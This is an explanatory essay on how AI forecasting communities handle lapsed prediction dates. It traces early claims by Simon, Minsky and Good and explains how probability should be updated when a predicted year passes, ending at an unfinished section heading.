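# How forecasting communities respond when predicted AI milestone dates pass

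## What a dated AI prediction says and what can happen when the date passes

People have forecast the arrival of human-level machine intelligence since the 1950s, and many of them named a year. In the 1960s the economist Herbert Simon expected that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that an explosion of machine-driven science would come in 1978. Neither prediction had come true when its date passed. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced many such early forecasts to their original sources. Researchers, company executives and forecasting groups have since made many more, and some of those dates have also passed.

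A *dated prediction* is a claim that AI will reach a stated milestone by or around a stated time. If that time passes without the milestone arriving, the prediction has a *lapsed date*. An *overtaken forecast* is one that failed because the milestone arrived earlier than the forecast allowed. A *forecasting community* is the group of people who make, share and judge forecasts of the same thing. It may be a research field, an online forum, an industry or a panel of forecasters.

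### Milestone, date, probability, conditions

A complete dated prediction has all four of these parts, though forecasters often leave the probability and the conditions unstated. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, published an unusually explicit one in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Its milestone is a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert predicted it would be in 2050.

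The 2050 date assumes that AGI is eventually built, and readers who forget this condition get a different forecast. If there is an 80% chance that AGI is ever built, and a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it is, then the chance of AGI by 2050 is 40%. The chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are rough because they combine medians from two separate answers. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2051, a reader who remembers only "experts say 2050" would call the panel wrong, although its answers implied that AGI was more likely than not to take longer or never come.

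Most later disputes concern the milestone. Two surveys of AI researchers use the initials HLMI for different milestones, so their dates are not directly comparable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) uses them for "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) uses them for "human-level machine intelligence", a less demanding milestone that is reached when machines collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019.

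Small changes in wording matter even within one survey. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would outperform humans at every task, and others when machines would be able to take over every occupation. The forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Grace and colleagues found the gap surprising, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and could not explain it. They also told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. That instruction is sensible for a survey, but it makes the prediction harder to judge later, because a milestone can become feasible without anyone building the system.

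The date in a prediction can be too vague to check. "Within a generation" and "in the visible future", both phrases from the early decades of the field, have no clear last day. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, then noted a critic's remark that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the last thirty years. To avoid what he called "relative-time ambiguity", he added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. These fixed years keep the deadline from moving each time someone repeats the prediction, and they allow it to fail if the event comes either too early or too late.

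When a prediction has no stated probability, people can supply their own after the date passes, but a stated probability can also mislead. Grace and colleagues report a 10% chance of their milestone by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, so if 2027 ends without it, that will be only weak evidence against the forecast. The answers also depended on how the question was worded. Respondents asked to name the year for a given probability put the 50% chance 17 years away, while those asked for the probability by a given year put it 34 years away. Sometimes a number reported as a probability is not one. In late 2025, readers discussing *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, objected to a 23% figure that its report had presented as the chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The experts had estimated what share of panelists would say that rapid progress best described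 the situation, and the institute corrected the wording.

Forecasters tend to state a prediction's conditions only after it misses, when they recall having assumed peace or steady funding. Some state them in advance. The researchers surveyed for the 2047 figure answered assuming that science continues without major disruption. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that in 2027 an AI will be able to replace a company's human AI researchers, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". An international halt would clearly void that forecast, but the word "substantial" leaves it unclear whether a few months of delay at one company would.

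### AGI, superintelligence and the singularity

Three milestones recur in these forecasts. The first is *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work humans can do. This definition is loose, and more precise ones disagree. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, describes a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that this leaves out physical tasks such as walking. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) take the abilities of a well-educated adult as the standard, split them into ten domains worth 10% each, and adapt tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-4 (2023) scored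 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both scored zero on storing new long-term memories, so a system could be brilliant at mathematics and still fall well short of AGI by this measure.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses six families of definition to assess the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. Three others did not, a definition based on economic substitution needed evidence about replaced labor, and the sixth position rejects yes-or-no verdicts. Aguilera Briones scored the claim alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts are open to challenge. The disagreement among them is harder to dismiss because the definitions measure different things.

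*Superintelligence* is a higher threshold. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills. The *singularity* is a period of very fast change brought about by machines smarter than humans, which go on to design still smarter ones. Vinge described it as the point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He allowed for other routes, including biological improvement of the human brain.

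Forecasters also increasingly name narrower events. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six events that people may mean when they talk about AI "timelines". They range from the first system with a particular ability to human extinction, and include the point when human decisions can no longer change the outcome. These events could be years apart.

### Median date, modal year and resolution criterion

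Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster spreads her belief about some milestone as follows. The numbers are invented.

| When the milestone arrives | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 20% | 30% |
| 2029 | 15% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 55% |
| 2031–2035 | 15% | 70% |
| 2036–2050 | 15% | 85% |
| After 2050, or never | 15% | 100% |

Her *modal year*, the single year she thinks most likely, is 2028. Her *median date*, by which she gives the milestone a 50% chance of having arrived, is in the middle of 2030. The two differ because the milestone cannot arrive in the past but could arrive decades after 2028. If a newspaper reports that she "predicts 2028" and the milestone has not arrived by the end of that year, she will look wrong, even though she gave that outcome a 70% chance.

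Journalists have made this mistake with real forecasts. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) built the scenario in *AI 2027* around a modal year of 2027, but their medians were somewhat later. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, several newspapers then compared that mode with newer medians, which made the forecasters' change of mind look bigger than it was.

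The table still cannot be used to score predictions without a *resolution criterion*, a rule written in advance for deciding whether a prediction came true. If the milestone is "AI writes a prize-winning novel", the criterion has to state which prizes count, how much a human may edit the text, and who decides whether an AI wrote it. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a question on the forecasting platform Metaculus, requires the developers to announce the system publicly, so one kept secret in a laboratory would not count. The Forecasting Research Institute lets a majority of its panelists decide whether AGI has been achieved, so the forecast is partly a forecast of their opinions.

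Even a written rule can become impossible to apply. Epoch AI, a research group, helped analyze a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. One question was whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for AI persuasion from medium to high. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of risk categories that April, so nobody could settle the question. If a forecaster supplies no rule, an outsider may have to write one. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to turn a loosely worded expectation from the AI company Anthropic into a prediction that events could prove false.

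### Who is forecasting

An individual who makes a public prediction, as Good and Vinge did, puts their reputation at stake. Later readers can usually find the reasoning behind the prediction, but often not a probability.

Surveys of researchers produce probabilities that no single person is accountable for. Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had recently published papers, fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, so there may be no respondent who believes the resulting date. The year by which high-level machine intelligence was given a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. This is not quite like one person changing their mind, because the first survey drew on two publication venues and the second on six, although Grace and colleagues checked and found that the wider sampling had little effect. They also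 point out that knowing how to build AI does not make someone good at forecasting it.

A platform or a panel comes closer to a running record. On Metaculus, about 1,900 people have contributed to an estimate that stood at 15 April 2030 in late 2026. The estimate changes as they revise their forecasts, so any claim about what the platform "predicted" should give the estimate's date. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people again, so changes in their answers reflect real changes of mind. In 2025, 264 experts and superforecasters (people with records of unusual accuracy in forecasting tournaments) answered its question about AI's impact on society, and they answered it again nine months later.

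A written scenario tells a story month by month, and *AI 2027* is the best-known example. The many specific events in such a scenario give a judge a lot to check, but they also guarantee that some will be wrong, even when the story is broadly right.

Company executives know more than outsiders about unreleased systems, but they also have products to sell and money to raise. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in early 2025 that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things", while Elon Musk had expected AI smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. Musk's date has passed, but the period Amodei gave has not ended. As Gizmodo reports them, neither prediction included a test for deciding whether it had come true.

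### What can follow

After a date lapses, or when it plainly will, a community can respond in four main ways, and it can mix them.

*Revision* keeps the milestone and changes the date or the probability. In 1962 Good named 1978, but Muehlhauser records that by 1970, before that date had passed, Good was predicting an "ultraintelligent machine" for about 1994, give or take ten years.

*Redefinition* keeps the date, or the claim of success, and changes what counts as the milestone. Suppose a forecaster predicted AGI by 2025, meaning a machine able to do any intellectual job. He would be redefining the milestone if he then said the prediction had come true because chatbots outperformed educated adults on many tests. Sceptics can do the opposite by making the criteria stricter each time a machine meets them, and Hendrycks and colleagues call the term AGI "a constantly moving goalpost". Aguilera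 Briones observes that whoever sets the definition also determines when someone may declare that AGI has arrived, and that this moment can affect company valuations and trigger regulation.

*Silence* means that people stop making the forecast. After about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, and Muehlhauser knows of no survey on its timing between 1972 and 2005. He attributes this partly to researchers having learned from their earlier optimism. Silence can therefore be a form of learning, but it leaves people who track forecasts with nothing new to check.

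*Loss of credibility* means that people outside a community stop trusting it. In 1966 an advisory committee found that no machine could translate general scientific text or would be able to soon, and the US government cancelled all its funding for machine translation projects.

An overtaken forecast, one whose milestone arrives earlier than predicted, can prompt any of these responses, but it is easier to miss than a lapsed one because critics have no set date on which to check it. A forecaster who said "by 2047" can also claim to have been right if the milestone arrives in 2027, even if he had thought that very unlikely. In the 2025 survey that Epoch AI helped to analyze, the median participant expected three leading AI companies to reach a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, and they reached $30.4 billion. On a set of cybersecurity problems, the median forecast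 was a score of 62%, and the best system reached 82%. The participants made these underestimates even though they mostly expected very fast progress. The same group guessed too high on a programming test, forecasting 88% against an actual 81%, so the direction of a group's error on one question is weak evidence of the direction of its error on the next.

### The order of questions

Someone judging a community's response can answer these questions in order. The early ones matter most because a mistake about the original claim makes the later answers unreliable.

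1. What did the forecaster actually claim, with what probability and on what conditions?
2. Given that probability, how much should the miss change anyone's mind?
3. Is the forecaster's account of the miss an explanation, or an excuse that would have served whatever happened?
4. Did the milestone change, and if so, did the new wording clarify the old claim or replace it?
5. If the date keeps moving, have the conditions for progress failed too, such as the money the forecast assumed?
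6. If the milestone arrived late and only in part, how much of the original claim came true?
7. What did the community do as a group, both right after the miss and over the following decades?
8. Did outsiders withdraw trust or funding, and did the forecasts cause it?
9. Would the same judge have noticed, and held to the same standard, a forecast that failed because AI came early?

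## Recovering the original claim: the promises of the 1950s and 1960s

Most people read the early AI predictions second-hand, in a line or two of a later book or article. These versions often leave out a qualification, and sometimes the date is wrong or the supposed speaker denies having said it. For several famous predictions, checking the first published text changes the deadline or the judgment of whether the prediction came true.

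### Four predictions for 1967

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had helped write one of the first AI programs, made four predictions in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), which Simon had delivered as a banquet address in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. Each prediction allowed ten years, so all four fell due in November 1967. When Simon went through them again with the journalist Doug Stewart for the *Omni* magazine interview *Herbert A. Simon* (1994), his wording was looser.

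| The 1958 prediction | Simon's version in 1994 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | A computer would be world chess champion | Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | A computer would prove a significant theorem | A program solved the Robbins problem in 1996, but a person had posed it |
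| A computer will write music that critics credit with considerable aesthetic value | A computer would compose music of aesthetic interest | No agreed date |
| Most psychological theories will be computer programs, or qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs | Most psychological theories would be computer programs | Not by 1967; the computational view of the mind spread from the late 1970s |

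As worded in 1958, none of the four predictions had clearly come true by the deadline. Gregory Sullivan graded them in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* (1997), a mailing-list post. He accepted Deep Blue's win as fulfilling the chess prediction, although the match was not for an official title. His closest candidate in mathematics was the Robbins problem, an algebra question from the 1930s that software at Argonne National Laboratory had settled the year before. The software found the proof but did not pose the question, so a judge who insists on the word "discover" would date the prediction's fulfillment later.

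Simon told Stewart that everything except the chess prediction had come true within the ten years. His evidence for the music prediction was his own test. He played recordings of two computer compositions from the University of Illinois to several professional musicians, without telling them what they were hearing, and they found the music aesthetically interesting. "I didn't say it had to be great music", he added, but he had said that critics would grant it considerable aesthetic value. By the standard of his test, the prediction was true before he made it. In the 1957 speech, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints at length, he also reported that the Illinois computer was already composing and that "a competent judge" found the result aesthetically interesting.

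Simon's claim about psychology is just as hard to accept. In *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein examined the annual reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, where one might expect early enthusiasm for the new approach, and found that the center was running no simulations of thinking as late as 1969. Simon recalled that most of the younger psychologists in his own department had resisted the approach. It caught on once researchers had personal computers, about a decade after the deadline.

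Conversable Economist's version of the psychology prediction stops at "qualitative statements" and omits the words about computer programs. Psychologists had always written theories as qualitative statements, so the shortened prediction could hardly fail. Wording also helps explain why graders disagree so widely. Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019) gives the four predictions in a critic's paraphrase and counts only the chess prediction as having ever come true, whereas Simon counted the other three as true by 1967.

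Simon admitted that he had been wrong about chess. He told Stewart that he had been "off by a factor of four", and that it would take forty years instead of ten. Deep Blue won three years after that interview and thirty-nine and a half years after the speech, very close to his revised estimate. His "alibi", as he called it, was that he had expected a huge increase in work on computer chess, which never came. The 1958 prediction included no such condition, and its only exception was for rules that barred computers.

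According to Gobet's *Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001)*, Simon thought after the match that the prediction had been vindicated and its error was rather small, but he was disappointed that brute force had won instead of the selective search he studied. But in their essay in *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (1997), Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata credited most of the machine's recent improvement to better chess knowledge. Neither view changes the grade, because the prediction specified no method. In an email exchange with the computer scientist William Rapaport, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), Simon still called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make them again.

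### Simon's twenty years

Simon's other famous prediction is that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to 1965, when it appeared in his book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. AGIRecord, an online register of AI predictions, therefore sets the deadline at 1985 in its entry *simon-1965*. Muehlhauser found the sentence in a text from 1960, which moves the deadline to 1980. Simon was wrong on either date, but the misdating matters to anyone tracking how optimism rose and fell, because it makes a claim from the field's first years look like one from the mid-1960s.

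The register also omits the passage around the sentence. In it, Simon forecast which jobs people would hold in twenty years. He expected them to keep those where they had a comparative advantage, meaning the jobs in which machines outdid them by least. His list included some manual work, operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have been predicting anything like human-level AI. That seems a little generous, because comparative advantage explains why people would still have jobs even if machines could do all of them, so it is compatible with the strongest reading of the sentence. The passage does show that Simon did not expect machines to replace everyone by 1980.

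The milestone has still not arrived for every kind of work. Three years after his deadline, Simon spoke about the pace of progress at a business club meeting, which Staples (1983) reported in *Computer Intelligence*. He saw "no discernible limits" to what people could program computers to do. Discussing robots, he conceded that others had oversold the short-run prospects and that "the rate of change, I think, has been exaggerated a little bit". In Staples's account, he did not connect this with his own forecast. Simon also said that a college professor had proved much easier to automate than a bulldozer operator. He presented this as a lesson of the field's history, but it also fits the list he drew up in 1960, which has proved the most accurate part of that forecast.

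### Minsky's generation and the *Life* quotation

Marvin Minsky, who helped found AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" few "compartments of intellect" would remain beyond machines and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". He wrote that he was "convinced" of this but gave no probability. If a generation lasts 25 to 30 years, his predicted date fell between 1992 and 1997.

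Machines had not come close by then. In August 1997, just after Deep Blue's win, Simon and Munakata still described computers as "far behind people" in complex everyday environments. Whether machines have reached the milestone since depends on how many compartments the original claim allows to remain.

Minsky's later comments concern the field's slow progress more than his own forecast. According to a 1984 *Fortune* article that Muehlhauser quotes, Minsky and the AI researcher Roger Schank argued that the expert systems then in fashion mostly used twenty-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical. They thought real advances would require new ideas in programming. In a later piece on Edge, Minsky found it "strange how little progress we've seen" in the design of problem-solving programs. Simon attributed his failed chess forecast to a lack of effort, whereas Minsky thought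 researchers had been working on the wrong things or lacked the right ideas.

People often attribute a much bolder prediction to Minsky. In November 1970 *Life* magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being". It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and its powers would be "incalculable" within months after it reached genius level. That put the deadline between 1973 and 1978, and no such machine existed by then.

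There are good reasons to doubt that Minsky said it. Muehlhauser collected the evidence from histories of the field. The historians Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier report that Minsky protested in writing when the article came out, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". He had a motive to disown it, but Bertram Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, also complained of imaginary quotations and of descriptions of robot demonstrations that never took place. Darrach misspelled Shakey's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald" and suggested that the robot could explore the moon for months unaided. But according to Crevier, it could barely manage a straight corridor.

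Nobody seems to have found Minsky's letter of protest, so the question isn't fully settled. Even so, a disputed quotation from such a careless article should not count as Minsky's prediction. It is reasonable evidence of what the magazine's readers were told to expect. Darrach also wrote that other researchers thought the timetable wishful and commonly asked for fifteen years, but his reporting is the source for those remarks too.

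Minsky's account of what he believed in 1970 has problems too. In the 1997 interview he recalled sharing the "realism" of John McCarthy, another founder of the field, who thought that hard work would produce an intelligent machine in "four to four hundred years". Muehlhauser could find no record of Minsky endorsing this before 1981, or of McCarthy saying anything similar before 1977. The recollection also fits badly with Minsky's 1967 book, in which he was convinced that a generation would be enough. He either changed his mind within three years or later remembered himself as more cautious than he had been. He was less rash in 1970 than the *Life* quotation suggests, but probably more optimistic than he recalled.

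### Claims that had no date

In his 1957 speech, Simon followed four numbered ten-year predictions with a broader claim that the range of problems machines could handle would grow until "in a visible future" it matched the range of the human mind. He gave no date for this claim, but readers tend to assume the same deadline applies to it. Conversable Economist comes close to this by describing the whole speech as having a horizon of about ten years. Muehlhauser is more careful: he thinks Simon sounded as if he expected very general AI within a few decades, but says the meaning is unclear. A judge can fairly call the claim overoptimistic, but not a missed deadline, because Simon never set one for it.

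Hedges disappear in the same way. In 1961 Minsky, then 33, said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". He died in 2016 without seeing it happen, but that does not show he was wrong, because he said only that it might happen.

Some people at the time did better by being open about their uncertainty. In 1959 I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", a range of about 13 to 30 years, or roughly 1972 to 1989. This assumed that someone would build one within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1965 he judged it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive before 2000. These estimates turned out too optimistic, but a critic who quotes only his 1962 guess of 1978 wrongly suggests that he was confident of a single year.

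### How typical the optimists were

Even an accurate quotation shows only what one person thought. Simon and Newell met immediate opposition in the same journal. In *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* (1958), the mathematician Richard Bellman gave advice that sounds ironic to anyone hoping to become a prophet with honor: "Never make negative predictions." He called it irresponsible to write about machines that think, learn and create without explaining what those words meant. Simon and Newell replied in *Letter to the Editor—Reply* (1958) that they meant exactly what people mean when they use the words about humans. The computer-chess researcher Hans Berliner remembered laughing at the chess prediction because he knew too much about chess. His memoir, reproduced in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, places the prediction in a 1956 presidential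 address, so even people who were paying attention could misremember where and when Simon made it.

Some people closer to AI also had doubts. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky suggested that an existing IBM computer with more memory might match human intelligence in fairly broad areas. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who had attended the 1956 Dartmouth College workshop where AI got its name, largely agreed with Pierce. Two years later Shannon wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. Muehlhauser, who recovered these exchanges, points out that most early AI publications contain no forecast. Researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it.

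In the earliest known survey, from 1972, the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked computer scientists in or near the field when computers would show adult human intelligence. Michie described 67 respondents, while AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, counts 63 answers. About 27% said within twenty years, 32% said twenty to fifty years and 42% said longer. The median answer therefore fell between 1992 and 2022. Fifty years, which people often report as the median, is only the upper end of that range, because Michie seems to have offered no option between twenty and fifty.

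The largest group in the survey was also the most cautious, and it was right under any strict definition of adult human intelligence. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the whole field expected thinking machines within a few years. But it does not show that researchers were equally cautious in 1960. The failure of machine translation was well known by 1972, and some respondents may have had much shorter timelines a decade earlier.

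Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a larger collection of 257 predictions, which researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the future of AI, had gathered by searching the literature back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a time for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He took the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the midpoint of a range, and used his judgment on phrases such as "within thirty years". This makes the predictions comparable but records them less accurately. For example, McCarthy said in 1977 that AI would take "five to 500 years", and the midpoint rule would turn his refusal to name a date into a forecast for 2229.

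Twenty-one of the 62 expert predictions and 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions put AI between 16 and 25 years away. This cluster is the main evidence for the common complaint that AI is always about twenty years off. But two-thirds of the expert predictions fell outside that range, and Armstrong and Sotala call the cluster weak evidence that experts favor it. They also tested the theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. The theory failed because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

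Armstrong and Sotala then found that the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed had placed AI about as far ahead as the whole collection did. They inferred that recent predictions may well suffer from the same errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* found a flaw in this inference. Suppose in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in ten years, one in twenty and one in thirty. If there is still no AI at the end of 2010, six of the nine predictions have failed: three ten-year, two twenty-year and one thirty-year. Short predictions are overrepresented among the failures, even though people's habits never changed, because many of the longer ones have not yet come due. So if failed predictions looked about as far ahead as the full set, as they did in this collection, habits probably did change.

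AI Impacts therefore compared early and late predictions directly. Those from before and after 2000 looked much alike, but all six from before 1980 predicted a wait shorter than the overall median of thirty years. If early forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones, each would have had an even chance of falling below the median, and all six would do so less than 2% of the time. So the early public statements were unusually optimistic, though there are only six of them, and a person has to be fairly prominent or fairly bold for a statement to survive in the literature. Michie's much larger group was less optimistic than those six, and no more optimistic than respondents to ten surveys conducted after 2005.

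The later part of the collection has its own bias. Muehlhauser grouped 65 forecasts from one version of the collection by source. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Those three sources supply about 70% of the forecasts, and the people who assembled the collection had ties to the futurists. People from the machine-learning community might have found a different mix of forecasts.

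Muehlhauser's review, which he describes as incomplete and unsystematic, found that some of the first AI researchers, but not all, thought human-level AI might take only a couple of decades. The evidence supports that conclusion. Simon and Minsky were leaders of the field, and their optimism matters more than that of two ordinary researchers because leaders influence what others attempt and fund. A critic can fairly say that prominent founders of AI were wrong by decades, but can't extend that claim to AI researchers in general, because no known survey recorded what the others expected around 1960.

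## How much a missed date should change a forecast

When a predicted year ends without the milestone, the forecaster has to move the probability she gave that year to later years or to "never", and the laws of probability determine how much each should receive. Her new date will usually be later than the old one, even if she has learned only that the milestone hasn't arrived yet.

### Removing the years that have passed

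*The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) explains the arithmetic with a lost letter. There is an 80% chance that the letter is in a desk and a 20% chance that it is somewhere else. The desk has eight equally likely drawers, so each starts with a 10% chance. The searcher opens four drawers and finds nothing.

Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes* finds the new probability by treating the 20% chance that the letter is not in the desk as two extra, locked drawers, which makes ten equally likely places. After four of the desk's eight drawers turn out to be empty, six places remain and four of them are in the desk, so the chance that the letter is in the desk has dropped from 80% to 67%. After seven empty drawers, it is 33%. The chance of finding the letter in the next drawer rises during the search, from 10% at the start to 17% after four empty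 drawers and 33% after seven.

If the drawers stand for years, the example becomes an AI forecast with an 80% chance of arrival within eight years and a 20% chance of arrival later or never. After four years without AI, the forecaster should be less confident that it will arrive within the eight years, but more confident that it will arrive next year. Both changes follow from the same evidence, though an outsider might think them inconsistent.

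The general rule works for any forecast. Let T be the time when the milestone arrives, and let F(t) be the probability, in the original forecast, that it arrives by time t. If the milestone has not arrived by time s, the probability that it arrives by some later time t is

P(T ≤ t | T > s) = (F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s))

The vertical bar means "given that". The numerator is the probability the forecaster originally gave to the period between s and t. The denominator is the probability she had not assigned to the years now past. With the drawers, F(8) is 80% and F(4) is 40%, so the answer is 40 divided by 60, or 67% again.

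### A date that stays twenty years away

Suppose that at the start of 2020 a forecaster thinks a milestone has the same chance of arriving every year, about 3.4%. The chance that it doesn't arrive within twenty years is then 50%, so her median date is the start of 2040. Ten years pass without the milestone. Her original forecast gave a 29.3% chance of arrival within ten years and 64.6% within thirty. Using the rule, she divides the difference, 35.3 percentage points, by the 70.7% chance she gave to no arrival in the first ten years, and gets 50%. Her median date is now the start of 2050, still twenty years away.

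A predicted date that keeps moving back, as fusion power's has, is not necessarily dishonest, because a forecaster may think the milestone has the same chance of arriving each year. But a constant yearly chance implies that ten years of work brought the milestone no closer, or at least that the forecaster could not tell whether it did. Someone who says the field is halfway there cannot use this defence, because partial progress should raise the yearly chance and shorten the expected wait.

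The forecaster also assumed that she knew the yearly chance from the start. If she was unsure of it, the years without the event are evidence that it is low. Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) bases a forecast of AGI on this idea. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) illustrates it with a forecaster who starts with a 1 in 100 chance for the next year and then sees a hundred years pass without the event. If she held her first estimate loosely, she should cut it to 1 in 200. If it would take ten times as much evidence to move her estimate by the same amount, she should cut it only to 1 in 110.

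The loosely held version changes the twenty-year example a good deal. A forecaster who starts with a 1 in 21 chance has a median wait of twenty years. After ten years without the milestone, her median wait is thirty years, so she should move her date from 2040 to 2060. Moving it only to 2050 would be too small an update.

The weak point of this method is that how fast the estimate should fall depends on where it started. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for events that have never happened, would have given the researchers at Dartmouth in 1956 a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson chose a much lower starting chance, based on how long other ambitious technologies and mathematical problems had taken, and arrived at an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. By design, the method leaves out how capable AI systems already are, so it suits a forecaster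 who knows little about the field better than one who follows it.

### A missed modal year

Many forecasts concentrate probability in a few near years and have a long tail. The table shows a hypothetical forecast of this kind, made at the start of 2025, and how the conditioning rule would change it if 2027, its most likely year, ended without the milestone.

| When the milestone arrives | Forecast at the start of 2025 | Same forecast at the end of 2027 |
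|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5% | – |
| 2026 | 10% | – |
| 2027 | 20% | – |
| 2028 | 15% | 23% |
| 2029 | 10% | 15% |
| 2030 | 8% | 12% |
| 2031 | 7% | 11% |
| Later or never | 25% | 38% |

The first three years held 35% of the probability, so the forecaster divides each remaining probability by 0.65. Her median moves from the end of 2028 to the end of 2030. She has not changed her view of how AI develops, and she still thinks, for example, that 2028 is one and a half times as likely as 2029. But a journalist who compares the two medians will report that she has pushed her forecast back by two years.

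In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) reproduces a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028 and the median was 2030. By Ord's reading, Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance to the US presidential term that ends in January 2029, 35% to the next term, 13% to the one after that and 24% to later years. If the current term ends without such a system and nothing else changes his mind, the next term will have 35 of the remaining 72 points, or 49%. His median will then be in early 2033, about three years later than before. Ord warns that most people hear a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining" rather than as a median.

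### Two rival theories

A missed date can also count against the theory behind a forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks two theories of AI progress are equally likely. The fast theory gave an 80% chance that AI would arrive by a certain date, the slow theory gave 10%, and the date passed without AI.

In 100 such cases, the fast theory would be true in 50 and the slow theory in the other 50. AI would fail to arrive by the date in 10 of the fast cases and 45 of the slow ones. A forecaster who sees the date pass without AI arriving is in one of those 55 cases, and the fast theory is true in only 10 of them. Its probability has therefore fallen from 50% to about 18%.

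The fall is this large because the two theories gave such different probabilities. If they had given 60% and 40%, the miss would have lowered the probability that the fast theory was right only from 50% to 40%. The survey by Grace and colleagues gave a 10% chance by 2027. If its forecast and a theory that ruled out arrival by then were equally likely to be right, the forecast's probability of being right would fall only from 50% to 47% after 2027 passed without the milestone.

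Starting confidence also matters. Someone who was 90% sure of the fast theory should still give it 67% after the miss. If a second date passes for which the theories again implied probabilities of 80% and 10%, she should drop to 31%. Standing by a theory after one failed date can therefore be reasonable if she had good grounds for the 90%, but it becomes much harder to justify with each further miss.

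A forecaster who had already blended the two theories into one set of yearly probabilities does not need to reweight them separately. Applying the conditioning rule to the blend automatically shifts weight towards the slow theory.

### Evidence that comes before the date

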